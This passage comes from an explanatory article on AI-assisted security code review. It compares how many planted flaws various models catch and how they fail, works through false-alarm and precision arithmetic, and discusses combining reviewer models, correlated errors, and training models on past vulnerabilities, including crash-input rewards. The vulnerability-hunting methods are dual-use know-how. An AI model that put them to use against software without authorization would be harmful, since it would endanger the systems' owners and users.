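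GPT-5.5 found 21 of the 40 flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 13, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 7. These models are a generation or more behind the leaders in SecPRBench. With only 40 cases, GPT-5.5's recall could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 67%. GPT-5.5 also judged the reports, including its own.

What interests me here is how the models failed, because it was almost the reverse of SecPRBench.

Depending on the model, 74% to 90% of misses were empty reports. Opus 4.7 returned 12 of its 40 reviews without opening any files, mostly when the diff was small, such as a one-line parameter change or a new feature flag.

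The prompt probably explains much of this. Airbnb tells the model to drop findings below 70% confidence and to miss a theoretical problem rather than create noise. The main SecPRBench prompt instructs the model to report every plausible failure and allows it to state its uncertainty. When Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri switched to a broader prompt and had the models audit code that already contained a known flaw, Sonnet 4.6 found 35 of 49 flaws and Opus 4.7 found 18. That prompt also included worked examples and a list of files to audit, so its broader wording may not explain all of the difference. Still, the results suggest that a strict prompt keeps models from reporting flaws they can find.

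Some misses came from weak reasoning instead. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 reviewed the same code, which let callers bypass an authorization check. Sonnet described it as an unconventional coding approach, while GPT-5.5 identified that anyone could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in. All three models consistently missed business-logic flaws.

### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

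A reviewer that can block a merge can also seem more effective than it is, because it may block a vulnerable change over an unrelated issue. The programmer may then fix that issue and merge the vulnerability.

Chen and colleagues, who built PRGuard, measure this with a benchmark called MalPR-Bench. It has 89 vulnerable pull requests and 50 harmless ones from 44 repositories. They score three things separately. *V* is true if the reviewer blocks the vulnerable change, *I* if it identifies the right flaw, and *E* if it supports that diagnosis with correct evidence from the repository. An attributable block requires all three:

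*A* = *V* ∧ *I* ∧ *E*

One test used 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities in production code, each with a working proof. PRGuard, running on the open-weight model DeepSeek v4-pro, and CodeRabbit, a popular commercial reviewer, each blocked 10 of the 12 pull requests. All 10 of PRGuard's blocks were attributable to the actual vulnerability, but only 4 of CodeRabbit's were. In one of the other six, the old lookup code didn't confine an identifier to the user's own project, but CodeRabbit flagged how a web page displayed a secret.

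These 12 cases favor PRGuard because PRGuard found them. Chen and colleagues collected about 890 candidate changes, filtered them to about 80, and ran PRGuard with GPT-5.5 on those. It blocked 19, and manual checking and a working attack confirmed 12 of them. Chen and colleagues therefore left the GPT-5.5 version out of the main comparison. But the DeepSeek version uses the same prompts and evidence-gathering method, so it probably also benefits from the selection.

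Both reviewers were also tested on 19 cases whose selection didn't involve PRGuard. Subtracting the production cases from the published totals shows that CodeRabbit blocked 14 of these and identified the flaw in 12, while PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked 12 and identified the flaw in 9. PRGuard's advantage disappears, and so does most of the gap between CodeRabbit's blocks and its correct diagnoses. The type of flaw may partly explain this. Nine of the 12 production cases involve a missing check, like the invoice flaw, compared with five of the other 19. Each reviewer blocked nine of these 14 missing-check cases, but PRGuard identified the flaw in nine and CodeRabbit in three. Reviewers do sometimes block real vulnerabilities for the wrong reason, but the rate of six in ten shouldn't be taken as typical.

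On a larger set of 63 cases that excludes the production flaws, PRGuard made 41 attributable blocks with GPT-5.5 and 44 with DeepSeek. Of those cases, 37 were the easy kind with a visibly removed protection, and both models identified the flaw in all of them. GitHub's CodeQL had applicable rules for 21 of the 31 cases that PRGuard and CodeRabbit shared, but identified none of the flaws.

### What happens on ordinary changes?

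None of these tests measures precision on ordinary changes. In SecPRBench, no report on a repaired change counted as detecting the removed flaw, because the judge gives credit only when the flaw is present in the code. The judge would reject any false report of the removed flaw, so this result doesn't show that models made none. In Airbnb's test, a finding that matches no known flaw could be a false alarm or a real vulnerability that nobody has reported yet.

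On MalPR-Bench, PRGuard wrongly blocked 5 of the 50 harmless pull requests with GPT-5.5 and 4 with DeepSeek, a false-alarm rate of 8% to 10%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 3% to 20%. The harmless pull requests are completed security fixes, which are probably more confusing to a reviewer than a new button or a corrected spelling mistake.

When vulnerable changes are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alerts wrong. In an example with invented but reasonable numbers, a team reviews 1,000 changes, of which 10 (1%) are vulnerable. A checker with 75% recall flags 7.5 of those 10 on average. If it also flags 5% of the 990 harmless changes, it raises 49.5 false alarms. Only 7.5 of its 57 alerts are correct, a precision of about 13%.

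In general, if a share *b* of changes are vulnerable, the checker has recall *r*, and it raises false alarms on a share *f* of harmless changes, then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would be only 17% even if the checker caught all 10 vulnerable changes. For half of its alerts to be correct at 75% recall, the team would need to cut false alarms to about 0.8% of harmless changes.

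The share of vulnerable changes matters just as much, and it varies between projects. In *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) counted about one vulnerable commit for every 17 safe ones in FFmpeg and one for every 217 in the Linux kernel. They treated any commit without a known flaw as safe, so the true shares of vulnerable commits are presumably higher. If a model had the same 75% recall and flagged the same 5% of safe commits, its precision would be about 47% on FFmpeg and 6% on Linux.

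Testing on roughly equal numbers of vulnerable and safe changes often hid this problem in older research. VIC-RAgent, the multi-agent system from Chen, Sun and colleagues, reached 70% precision on 106 vulnerable commits and 135 fixes. It flagged 22 of the fixes, a false-alarm rate of 16%. At the same error rates, precision on the 1,000 changes in the example would fall to about 3%.

Whether 5% is a realistic false-alarm rate for current tools depends on what counts as an alarm. In SecPRBench, Opus 5.5 reported at least one finding on 85% of the repaired changes, and GLM 5.3 did so on 97%. Some of those findings may be real, and repaired changes aren't typical, but a team that treated every comment as an alarm would get an alarm on almost every pull request. It would have to filter findings by severity or confidence, and any filter strict enough to bring alarms down to 5% would probably remove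 some real flaws too, so the 75% recall in the example may be unattainable at that false-alarm rate.

OpenAI appears to have tuned its product to raise far fewer alerts. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the launch announcement from March 2026, reports 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days. Even if all of these findings were wrong, there would be only about one serious false alarm per 100 commits. OpenAI also reports that false positives fell by more than half during testing, but it doesn't give the starting level or say how many real flaws the scanner missed. Without those numbers, customers can't tell whether the scanner reports few findings because it is precise or because it misses real flaws.

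An AI system called Sashiko reviews every patch sent to the main Linux kernel mailing list, looking for all bugs and not just vulnerabilities. Its developer, Roman Gushchin, found that it caught 53% of 1,000 bugs that human reviewers had missed, according to *The Sashiko patch-review system*, a notice from the news site LWN. bexelbie (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, describes a dispute over its precision between two maintainers, Andrew Morton and Lorenzo Stoakes. Morton wants to make Sashiko a required part of reviewing memory-management code and points to a hit rate of about 60%. Stoakes objects that this rate is measured per review instead of per comment. A review with one correct comment and four wrong ones counts as a hit, but the programmer still has to investigate all five. A tool that looked only for vulnerabilities would find it harder to reach 60%, since vulnerabilities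 are far rarer than ordinary bugs.

False alarms also add to the cost of a scan. At $0.44 per change, Opus 5.5 would review the 1,000 changes for $440, or about $60 for each vulnerability it caught. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 49.5 false alerts would add about 12 hours of work, which would cost most companies more than the model. Defending Code would add roughly $3,300 and catch less than one extra vulnerability on average, so each additional catch would cost over $4,000, not counting the time spent reading its longer reports. A browser maker might be willing to pay that, but the online shop would probably do better to use the harness only on changes to its login and payment code.

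## Does a second model catch the first one's mistakes?

A second model catches some of the flaws the first one misses, but fewer than expected from their separate scores, because models tend to miss the same ones. A team can also use a second model to throw out false alarms. These two jobs conflict, so the first decision is what to do when the models disagree.

### Three ways to combine two models

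With pooling, the team keeps every finding that either model reports, and with agreement, only those that both report. With refutation, one model searches and the other tries to disprove the findings, as the isolated agent in Cloudflare's harness does.

Suppose the team that reviews 1,000 changes, 10 of them vulnerable, adds a second model to its checker. Each model catches 75% of vulnerable changes and flags 5% of harmless ones, and we assume for now that their errors are independent. Both models miss a vulnerable change with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, so pooling their alerts catches about 9.4 of the 10. But at least one model flags a harmless change with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 9.75%, so pooling also produces 96.5 false alerts. If the team instead requires agreement between the models, it catches a vulnerable change 56% of the time and flags a harmless one only 0.25%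 of the time.

The result of refutation depends on how well the skeptic separates real findings from false ones. The last row assumes, for illustration only, that the skeptic keeps 90% of the real findings and 20% of the false ones.

| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 7.5 | 49.5 | 13% |
| Pooling | 9.4 | 96.5 | 9% |
| Agreement | 5.6 | 2.5 | 69% |
| Refutation | 6.8 | 9.9 | 41% |

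Pooling finds about two more flaws and nearly doubles the number of false alerts. Agreement produces a list short enough that a programmer might read all of it, but it lets more than four of the ten flaws into the release. Refutation falls between the two, and it takes less computation than either because the skeptic checks only the 57 changes the first model flagged. It can't find flaws the first model missed, though.

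The table counts flagged changes, and two models can flag the same change for different reasons. Requiring both to describe the same flaw would remove some accidental agreement, but a person or a third model would then have to decide whether two differently worded reports mean the same thing.

### What shared errors do to the arithmetic

Real models' errors aren't independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

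joint error = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong at a rate of *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>, and any joint error above that is extra overlap. The joint error rate can be at most the better model's own error rate, which it reaches if the weaker model repeats every mistake the better one makes. Models with error rates of 10% and 5% would therefore both be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, but could both be wrong as much as 5% of the time. Their separate error rates don't show how much their mistakes overlap.

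Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between models' answers in one comparison. Applying that number to both kinds of error in the 1,000-change example gives this:

| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, independent errors | 9.4 | 96.5 | 9% |
| Pooling, correlation of 0.25 | 8.9 | 84.8 | 10% |
| Agreement, independent errors | 5.6 | 2.5 | 69% |
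| Agreement, correlation of 0.25 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 30% |

Pooling hardly changes, but agreement loses more than half of its precision. Independent false alarms almost never coincide, so even a modest tendency for both models to flag the same harmless code multiplies the number of false agreements several times. At a correlation of 1, agreement and pooling both give the same results as a single model.

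The 0.25 figure comes from general true-or-false claims rather than code, so it may be too high or too low for security review. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of these claims. On three of the sets, after they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false.

Pairing models from different developers did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. In one version of the test, that share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. In another version, the share rose slightly. Both versions used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, mostly for reasons other than whether the models shared a developer. A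 team would therefore learn more from testing its own pair on known flaws than from knowing that the models have different developers.

A team with no known flaws to test on can still catch some shared errors by asking each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. For the online shop, the two statements might be that the invoice page checks ownership and that it doesn't. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The method misses errors where both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, and models that rarely contradict themselves make most of their shared errors this way.

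### Eight models, one set of flaws

SecPRBench allows a direct test of whether models' misses are independent, because eight models each reviewed the same 265 vulnerable changes. Their miss rates ranged from 22% for Grok 4.6 to 68% for MiniMax M3. If the misses were independent, multiplying the eight rates would give an expected 0.05 flaws missed by every model. All eight missed the same 23 flaws.

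| Models pooled | Flaws found, of 265 | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 207 | |
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 | 238 | 261.5 |
| The same three and Claude Opus 5.5 | 241 | 264.1 |
| All eight | 242 | Almost 265 |

Pooling models helps at first. Three strong models together found 90% of the flaws, compared with 78% for the best one alone. After that, adding more models helps very little. The four weaker models found only one flaw that the top four had missed, and together they cost about $4.92 per change, or roughly $1,300 if run on all 265 changes.

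Successive models from one developer overlap even more in what they miss. GPT-6 sol missed 63 flaws, and GPT-5.6 sol found only four of them. Both models missed the other 59, compared with about 28 expected if their misses were independent. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.56. A team that upgrades to the newer model would gain almost nothing by keeping the older one as a second opinion.

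The simplest explanation is that some flaws are hard for every model. Suppose each model catches five in six of the ordinary flaws, which make up 90% of the total, and none of the remaining 10%. Each model then has 75% recall. If the models' errors on ordinary flaws are independent, three models together would catch 89.6% of all flaws, and adding more could never raise that above 90%. The three leading models in SecPRBench together caught 89.8%. The match is partly luck, since real flaws don't divide neatly into two groups, but the example shows that models can miss the same flaws without copying each other's reasoning.

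Yang and colleagues list three other possible causes: shared training data, scoring criteria that are too hard to satisfy, and errors by the judge that affect every model's score. Their data can't separate these from difficulty. Of the 23 flaws, 13 are logic errors and 9 are in V8, which is consistent with difficulty being the cause. For most of the 23, at least four models reported some problem, but it was either a different problem or one the judge didn't accept.

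Models can find at least some of the 23 flaws, since Opus 5.5 found six of them using the Defending Code harness. On the 260 changes that both the harness and a plain review by the same model completed, the harness found 31 flaws that the plain review missed, the same number that GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 added to Grok's review. The plain review found 11 that the harness missed, and together they found 223, or 86%. Changing how a model searches may help as much as changing the model, though the harness's reports are much longer.

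### Why models overlap less when they search freely

A November 2026 study by Echo seems to suggest the opposite. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each search the same two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, all open source, with the same harness. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed duplicates, false positives, documented behavior and code that an attacker couldn't reach, 121 distinct issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

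Echo has a commercial interest in the result. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes it as a software supply chain company, and its chief technology officer used the study to argue that finding flaws is now the easy part and that validating and fixing them is the real problem. Outsiders can't check the count yet because Echo isn't naming the projects while it discloses the flaws to their maintainers. The 121 issues passed Echo's validation, but IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them "potential" security issues. Any remaining false positives would lower the overlap, since two models are less likely to report the same false positive than the same real flaw.

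The counts allow a rough estimate of the total number of issues, including those all three models missed, by the method ecologists use to estimate a fish population from repeated catches. Counting each issue once for every model that found it gives 143 finds. Counting the pairs of models that found the same issue gives 23. If each model independently found a share *p* of *N* issues, these numbers should be about 3*Np* and 3*Np*<sup>2</sup>. Dividing the second by the first gives *p* ≈ 16%, so *N* ≈ 300. All three models should then have found about 1.2 issues in common, and Echo reports one.

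So Echo's results look like three nearly independent searches that each found about a sixth of the issues present. The estimate of 300 issues is uncertain, because any remaining false positives would make it too high and issues that no current model can find would make it too low. But it suggests that little overlap is a sign of low recall at least as much as of the models having different strengths.

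Low recall is natural in an open-ended search. In SecPRBench, the diff leads every model to nearly the same files, and the benchmark ignores everything the models report except one known flaw per change. In Echo's test, each model had to choose where to look in a large codebase (one of the libraries has more than 80,000 lines) and presumably stopped before examining most of it closely. Models that search different parts of the code can find different flaws even if they are equally good at searching.

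Much of the difference might appear even between two runs of the same model, as it did with Cloudflare's early scanner. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, makes a similar point about a test by the security firm Aikido, which ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Variation between runs is normally a defect, but it can be useful when searching for vulnerabilities. Mitchell reports no repeated runs in Echo's study, so we can't tell from it how much of the variety came from using different models.

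Using a different model sometimes clearly helps. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that Claude Opus 4.6 found in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed every time. Running GPT-5.4 again would probably have wasted money. Prompts can matter too. The security consultancy SRLabs had one model write instructions for another, and *Beyond Fable* reports that changing the model that wrote them led to the discovery of materially different vulnerabilities.

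Pooling the models' findings is therefore attractive for a periodic scan of a whole repository. Echo paid $303 to run Mythos, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3, so adding the two cheaper models raised the bill by only 17%. GLM-5.3 found validated issues that Mythos missed, although it was the worst of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit.

The models' severity ratings also differed. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behavior rather than a vulnerability. Testing showed that its severity was low, so taking a vote or averaging the ratings would also have given the wrong answer.

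### A different model or a better one?

Testing whether the second reviewer should be a different model requires a comparison with a second run of the same model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports such a comparison, using 900 review sessions on 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The reviewer was either Opus 4.6 in a fresh session or one of three models from other developers. A program then matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

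One review by the original model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two reviews by the original model. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

But GPT-5.4 also found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the original model found in two. It may have been the stronger reviewer of this material, in which case replacing any weak review with one of its reviews would have helped. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews tests this. On the 145 errors for which both pairs were available, the mixed pair found 82 and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the experiment shows that adding a strong reviewer helps, but not that the benefit comes from using a different model.

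There is some evidence that the models catch different errors. The mixed pair found 85 errors, of which both reviewers found only 35, or 41%. Repeated reviews by the original model overlapped more, at about 52% on average. But two reviewers with these scores would have found about 96 errors between them if their misses were independent, so here too the models missed more of the same errors than expected. Weaker reviewers added little. A single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight model in the test, scored lower on F1 than a fresh review by the original model.

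The results are weaker evidence about security than they appear from the headline numbers. The planted errors were general mistakes, such as wrong facts and missing features, and two-thirds of the material wasn't code. On the code, the original model scored higher than any outside reviewer on F1, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. The 56.7% also comes from one of the better combinations of runs. Across the three runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs from the original model found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Song also excluded 44 sessions that had failed or had doubtful records. The material was in Korean, but most of the original model's reviews in the main comparison were in English. Because the matching program relied partly on shared keywords, it may have undercounted the errors the original model found.

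A better experiment would take two models that are equally good at finding vulnerabilities and compare one review by each with two reviews by either one alone. The leading models in SecPRBench have similar enough recall for this, but Yang and colleagues ran each only once per change. Until someone runs repeated reviews, a team choosing a second reviewer should probably pick the strongest model it can afford and treat having a different developer as a smaller bonus.

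### Reviewers with orders to refute

Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, tested refutation on real software, including OpenSSL, the file-system library libfuse and the color-management library lcms2. Over 31 days, agents proposed about 171 candidate vulnerabilities, and the review process rejected about 79% of them. It has four stages:

1. One agent argues that the candidate is a real vulnerability while two others try to refute it. The two skeptics receive only the claim, without the first agent's reasoning, so that a persuasive argument can't sway them.
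2. Two agents argue for the candidate and three argue against it. Some see the full history of the case and others start from nothing.
3. The system runs the code to check the claim, and agents challenge the severity score. They lowered it in eight of the nine cases that Agarwal measured.
4. A model from a different family, given only a short summary and the relevant places in the code, makes an independent critique.

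Agarwal estimates that the first stage rejected about 63% of candidates and the second about 42% of the rest. These figures account for nearly all the rejections, leaving almost none for the model from a different family, to which Agarwal attributes about five. The stage figures are therefore rough, as expected when one person assigns numbers afterward to a process that changed along the way. They do suggest that skeptics from the same family did most of the filtering. The model from a different family was more useful on libfuse, where it found three bugs that the other agents had missed and mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that they had approved.

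A high rejection rate doesn't show that the process is accurate, because rejecting every candidate would produce a rate of 100%. Some of the surviving candidates became CVE records or merged fixes, so the process did keep some real flaws. But nobody knows how many of the roughly 135 rejected candidates were also real.

At least one of the rejected candidates was a real vulnerability, a flaw in lcms2 that is now CVE-2026-41254. All the reviewers turned it down on the grounds that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes to trigger it. It survived only because a person overrode the verdict and an agent with a different assignment found that a 4.8-kilobyte file was enough.

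In OpenSSL the reviewers made the opposite mistake. Ten of them, including one from a more capable tier that acted as the final judge, all confirmed a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker gradually decrypt data because the program reacts differently to well-formed and badly formed encrypted messages. An agent with no history of the case then compiled OpenSSL and ran three tests. The two cases that should have differed gave identical results, so the flaw didn't exist. The reviewers had all assumed that a well-formed message always yields the real key. But when an attacker has altered the message, even a well-formed one yields a wrong key, which fails a later check exactly as a badly formed message does.

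Ten reviewers who share an assumption provide little more evidence than one. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar result for models that grade other models' work, in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Agreement is still some evidence whenever errors aren't perfectly correlated, so Agarwal goes a little too far in concluding that unanimity alone shouldn't raise anyone's confidence. But the rule is sensible for a team that can run a test instead.

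Reviewers can also share a mistake because they all lack the same information. Saikiran Madugula of the security company SonicWall gives a constructed example in *Finding Vulnerabilities at Scale*. Models from three families examine a function that writes text into a block of memory without checking the block's size, and all three call it vulnerable. An agent with access to the whole repository then reads the 11 places that call the function and finds that each reserves nine times the length of the input. The output can never exceed seven times that length, so the code is safe for now. Any of the three models might have reached the same conclusion if it had seen the callers.

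Madugula argues that a model from another family is good at catching invented code paths, because two models are unlikely to invent the same one, but that it doesn't help with biases the models share. SonicWall didn't test this in a controlled experiment, but the argument fits the OpenSSL case, where the reviewers misunderstood real code. When the second model sees only what the first one saw, giving it the callers, the build settings or a way to run the program is probably more useful than choosing one from another family.

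### When to run the code instead of counting votes

A team using more than two models can combine their answers by vote. In *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?*, Sabir, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several voting rules with four models on labeled code samples.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Report a flaw if any model does | Recall of 42%, precision of 16% |
| Report a flaw only if all models do | Missed most flaws |
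| Majority vote, or a vote weighted by model | Precision of about 51%, recall of about 28% |

(The recall in the last row is calculated from the published precision and F1.) Pooling, which reports a flaw whenever any model does, raised recall but lowered precision, and requiring unanimity did the reverse, as in the arithmetic for two models. Majority voting was a reasonable compromise, but it still missed about seven in ten flaws. Integer overflows, writes outside a block of memory and uses of null pointers were hard to detect under every rule. Pooling caught every case of SQL injection and cross-site scripting, two common web flaws.

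The models were GPT-3.5, a Llama 3 model, Mistral-7B and CodeLlama-7B. All are years out of date, and Mistral was useless on its own. Current models would score far higher. The flaws still missed after every vote are the more lasting result, because SecPRBench also included flaws that none of its eight much stronger models found.

In a related test of writing secure code, Sabir and colleagues found that systems in which models checked each other did worse than systems that also used CodeQL. On the harder set of tasks, 57% to 71% of the code from the model-only systems passed as secure, compared with 78% to 97% from those with CodeQL. But CodeQL also did the final grading, so the systems that used it could correct their code with the same tool that graded it. The advantage of an outside tool is probably real but smaller than the measured gap.

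Running the program is a better outside check because the result doesn't depend on how any model reads the code. If a test triggers the claimed failure in unmodified software, the flaw is real even if every reviewer rejected it. A test that directly measures the claimed effect and finds nothing, as happened with OpenSSL, should outweigh reviewers' endorsements, however many there are.

A failed attempt to trigger a flaw is weaker evidence, since the right input may exist but not have been found. The lcms2 reviewers could have tested many medium-sized files and learned little if they had chosen the wrong ones. Some flaws also leave no visible trace when triggered. In one SecPRBench case, the font library FreeType read beyond the part of a list it was supposed to use, but the program had reserved extra memory there, so the memory checker reported nothing. Someone had to use a debugger and read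 the code to determine whether the flaw was real.

Tests can also be wrong. In Agarwal's work on the cryptography library wolfSSL, a test appeared to confirm that the library leaked a secret value, but the test had detected a value it computed itself. When a model writes both the claim and the test, both may rest on the same assumption, just as two reviewers can share one. Rerunning the test on the patched code, as Cloudflare does, should expose many of these mistakes.

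Running tests on the findings also makes pooling much more practical. In the example of 1,000 changes, if tests reproduced 80% of the real flaws and wrongly confirmed 2% of the false ones (these rates are also invented), pooling two independent models' findings would leave about 7.5 confirmed real flaws and 1.9 false ones. One model without tests also finds 7.5 real flaws, but with 49.5 false alerts. The other 1.9 real flaws that the two models found would be among about 96 unconfirmed findings. Agreement between the models can help decide which of those a person should read first.

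A test for the shop's invoice page is easy to write. It creates two customers and checks whether one can open the other's invoice. The test takes a few seconds to run, and if the invoice opens, that confirms the vulnerability without a third model.

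## What can models learn from past vulnerabilities?

Models can learn to find new examples of familiar flaws. The best evidence comes from turning old fixes into search rules. Training on past flaws also raises scores, but often by less than the most prominent reported figures, and researchers rarely measure the gain on projects the model hasn't seen.

Suppose the online shop has repaired its invoice page and wants its checker to catch the next missing ownership check. It could train the model on the old flaw, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Or it could leave the weights alone and add a description of the flaw to the prompt, the text the model reads before each review. After training, the prompt doesn't have to mention the flaw, but nobody can go into the weights and delete a lesson that turns out to be wrong. A written description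 is easy to correct and works with a hosted model whose weights the shop can't change. However, it takes up space in the prompt, and it helps only if the harness picks the right description for the code change under review.

### Fine-tuning on flawed and repaired code

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of one task. Security fixes provide pairs of examples, each showing a function before and after the fix. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer more likely for each version. Because the two versions are nearly identical, in principle the model has to learn the difference that makes one of them vulnerable.

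Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, tested whether it does. They combined three public collections of C and C++ code, which gave them about 24,700 vulnerable functions and 19,400 repaired versions. They fine-tuned five small models on 90% of the data and tested them on the rest. They also built a second dataset with the same vulnerable functions but unrelated, supposedly safe functions in place of the repaired ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, when it reasons before answering:

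| Vulnerable functions mixed with | Fine-tuned? | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their repaired versions | No | 28% | 25% | 38% |
| Their repaired versions | Yes | 49% | 43% | 54% |
| Unrelated functions | No | 27% | 20% | 38% |
| Unrelated functions | Yes | 61% | 27% | 67% |

F1 rose by 16 points on the pairs, mostly because the model flagged more functions, both vulnerable and repaired. The gap between the share of vulnerable functions it flagged and the share of repaired ones grew only from 3 points to 6. More than half of the functions in this test are vulnerable, so a program that flagged every function would have an F1 above 70%. Of the five models trained on pairs to answer without reasoning, the best had an F1 of 68%, flagging 78% of the vulnerable functions and 68% of the repaired ones.

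With unrelated functions, the gap grew from 7 points to 34. So fine-tuning seems to have taught the model what security-sensitive code looks like, but much less about whether a particular piece of it is safe. Wrong labels may explain part of the poor result on pairs, because Huang and colleagues could say only that more than half of the labels in each of the three collections are right. They also split the data by commit, so the same projects could appear in both training and testing.

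*VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li et al., 2025) came closer to a test on unseen projects. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 13,000 samples of Python, C and C++. The training data included reasoning by two larger models, but only where it reached the right answer. When both larger models failed every attempt, the team wrote advice on analyzing that type of weakness and asked again, which recovered about 30% more data. An earlier attempt used only repaired functions as the safe examples. Because these often differed from the vulnerable versions by a single added line, the model learned shortcuts, so the team mixed in ordinary safe code.

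They then gave the model an agent harness and ran it on five AI Cyber Challenge projects that they had kept out of fine-tuning. It found about as many flaws as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the lowest false-alarm rate of the three. Sonnet's rate was easy to beat, since Sonnet flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions it checked in one project. Both comparison models are now old. The scoring counted a flaw as found if the model flagged any function that the official fix changed. The comparison also left out the same model without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning helped on these projects.

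### Rewards from running the code

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For vulnerabilities, the score can come from running the code, with no credit for a persuasive explanation. The model produces an input and earns the full reward if that input crashes the flawed version and leaves the repaired version running normally.

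In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on 260 tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source projects. In each task, the system receives the code and a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. One model, the planner, writes a short strategy, and a second model carries it out. Du and colleagues trained only the planner, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

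Complete success is rare early in training, so the reward also counts partial progress. Causing the wrong crash earns 8 points and causing the right one earns 12, and the main term of the reward is the logarithm of one plus the points. The planner writes strategies for the same task in groups of eight, and training compares each strategy's reward *R*<sub>i</sub> with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − group mean) / (group standard deviation + *ε*)

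The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. Training makes strategies with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight strategies earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. Partial credit makes such ties less likely.

Du and colleagues then tested the planner on 200 other tasks, with up to eight attempts at each. In the last three columns, each attempt could use notes from earlier attempts.

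| Model carrying out the strategy | Separate attempts, no planner | Notes, no planner | Notes, untrained planner | Notes, trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.0% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5% | 67.0% | 58.5% | 71.0% |

Training the planner raised success by 12 to 15 points. But the untrained planner did worse than no planner, so the gain over the best alternative was only 4 to 7.5 points. A gain that small could be partly due to chance, though all three models improved.

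Du and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini with the trained planner but without notes. Over eight attempts, this setup solved 91 tasks, compared with 85 for separate attempts without a planner, 106 with notes alone and 120 with both. Notes on its own failures therefore helped the system more than training did. Training helped more on the first attempt, when there are no notes yet, where it doubled GPT-5.5's success rate from 23.5% to 47%. Du and colleagues split the benchmark by task, so some held-out flaws may come from projects the planner trained on, and the gain on unseen projects is again unknown.

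Testing an input against the repaired version isn't always reliable. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, points out that if the fix was incomplete, a correct input will crash both versions and earn no reward. Unrelated changes between the versions can also alter the result. Du and colleagues seem to have met this problem in three tasks, where even the benchmark's own solution crashed both versions. The MiMo team instead accepts an input if the type and location of the crash match the original report from a memory checker. This avoids the problem of incomplete fixes, but it presumably rejects some inputs that trigger the right flaw and crash somewhere else.

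Training sets of this kind are growing quickly. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes 69,854 environments, each with a vulnerable program that a model can run and reset. Its developers started with 119,732 candidates and kept a case only if its proof of vulnerability worked repeatedly and, where they had a repaired version of the program, failed on that version.

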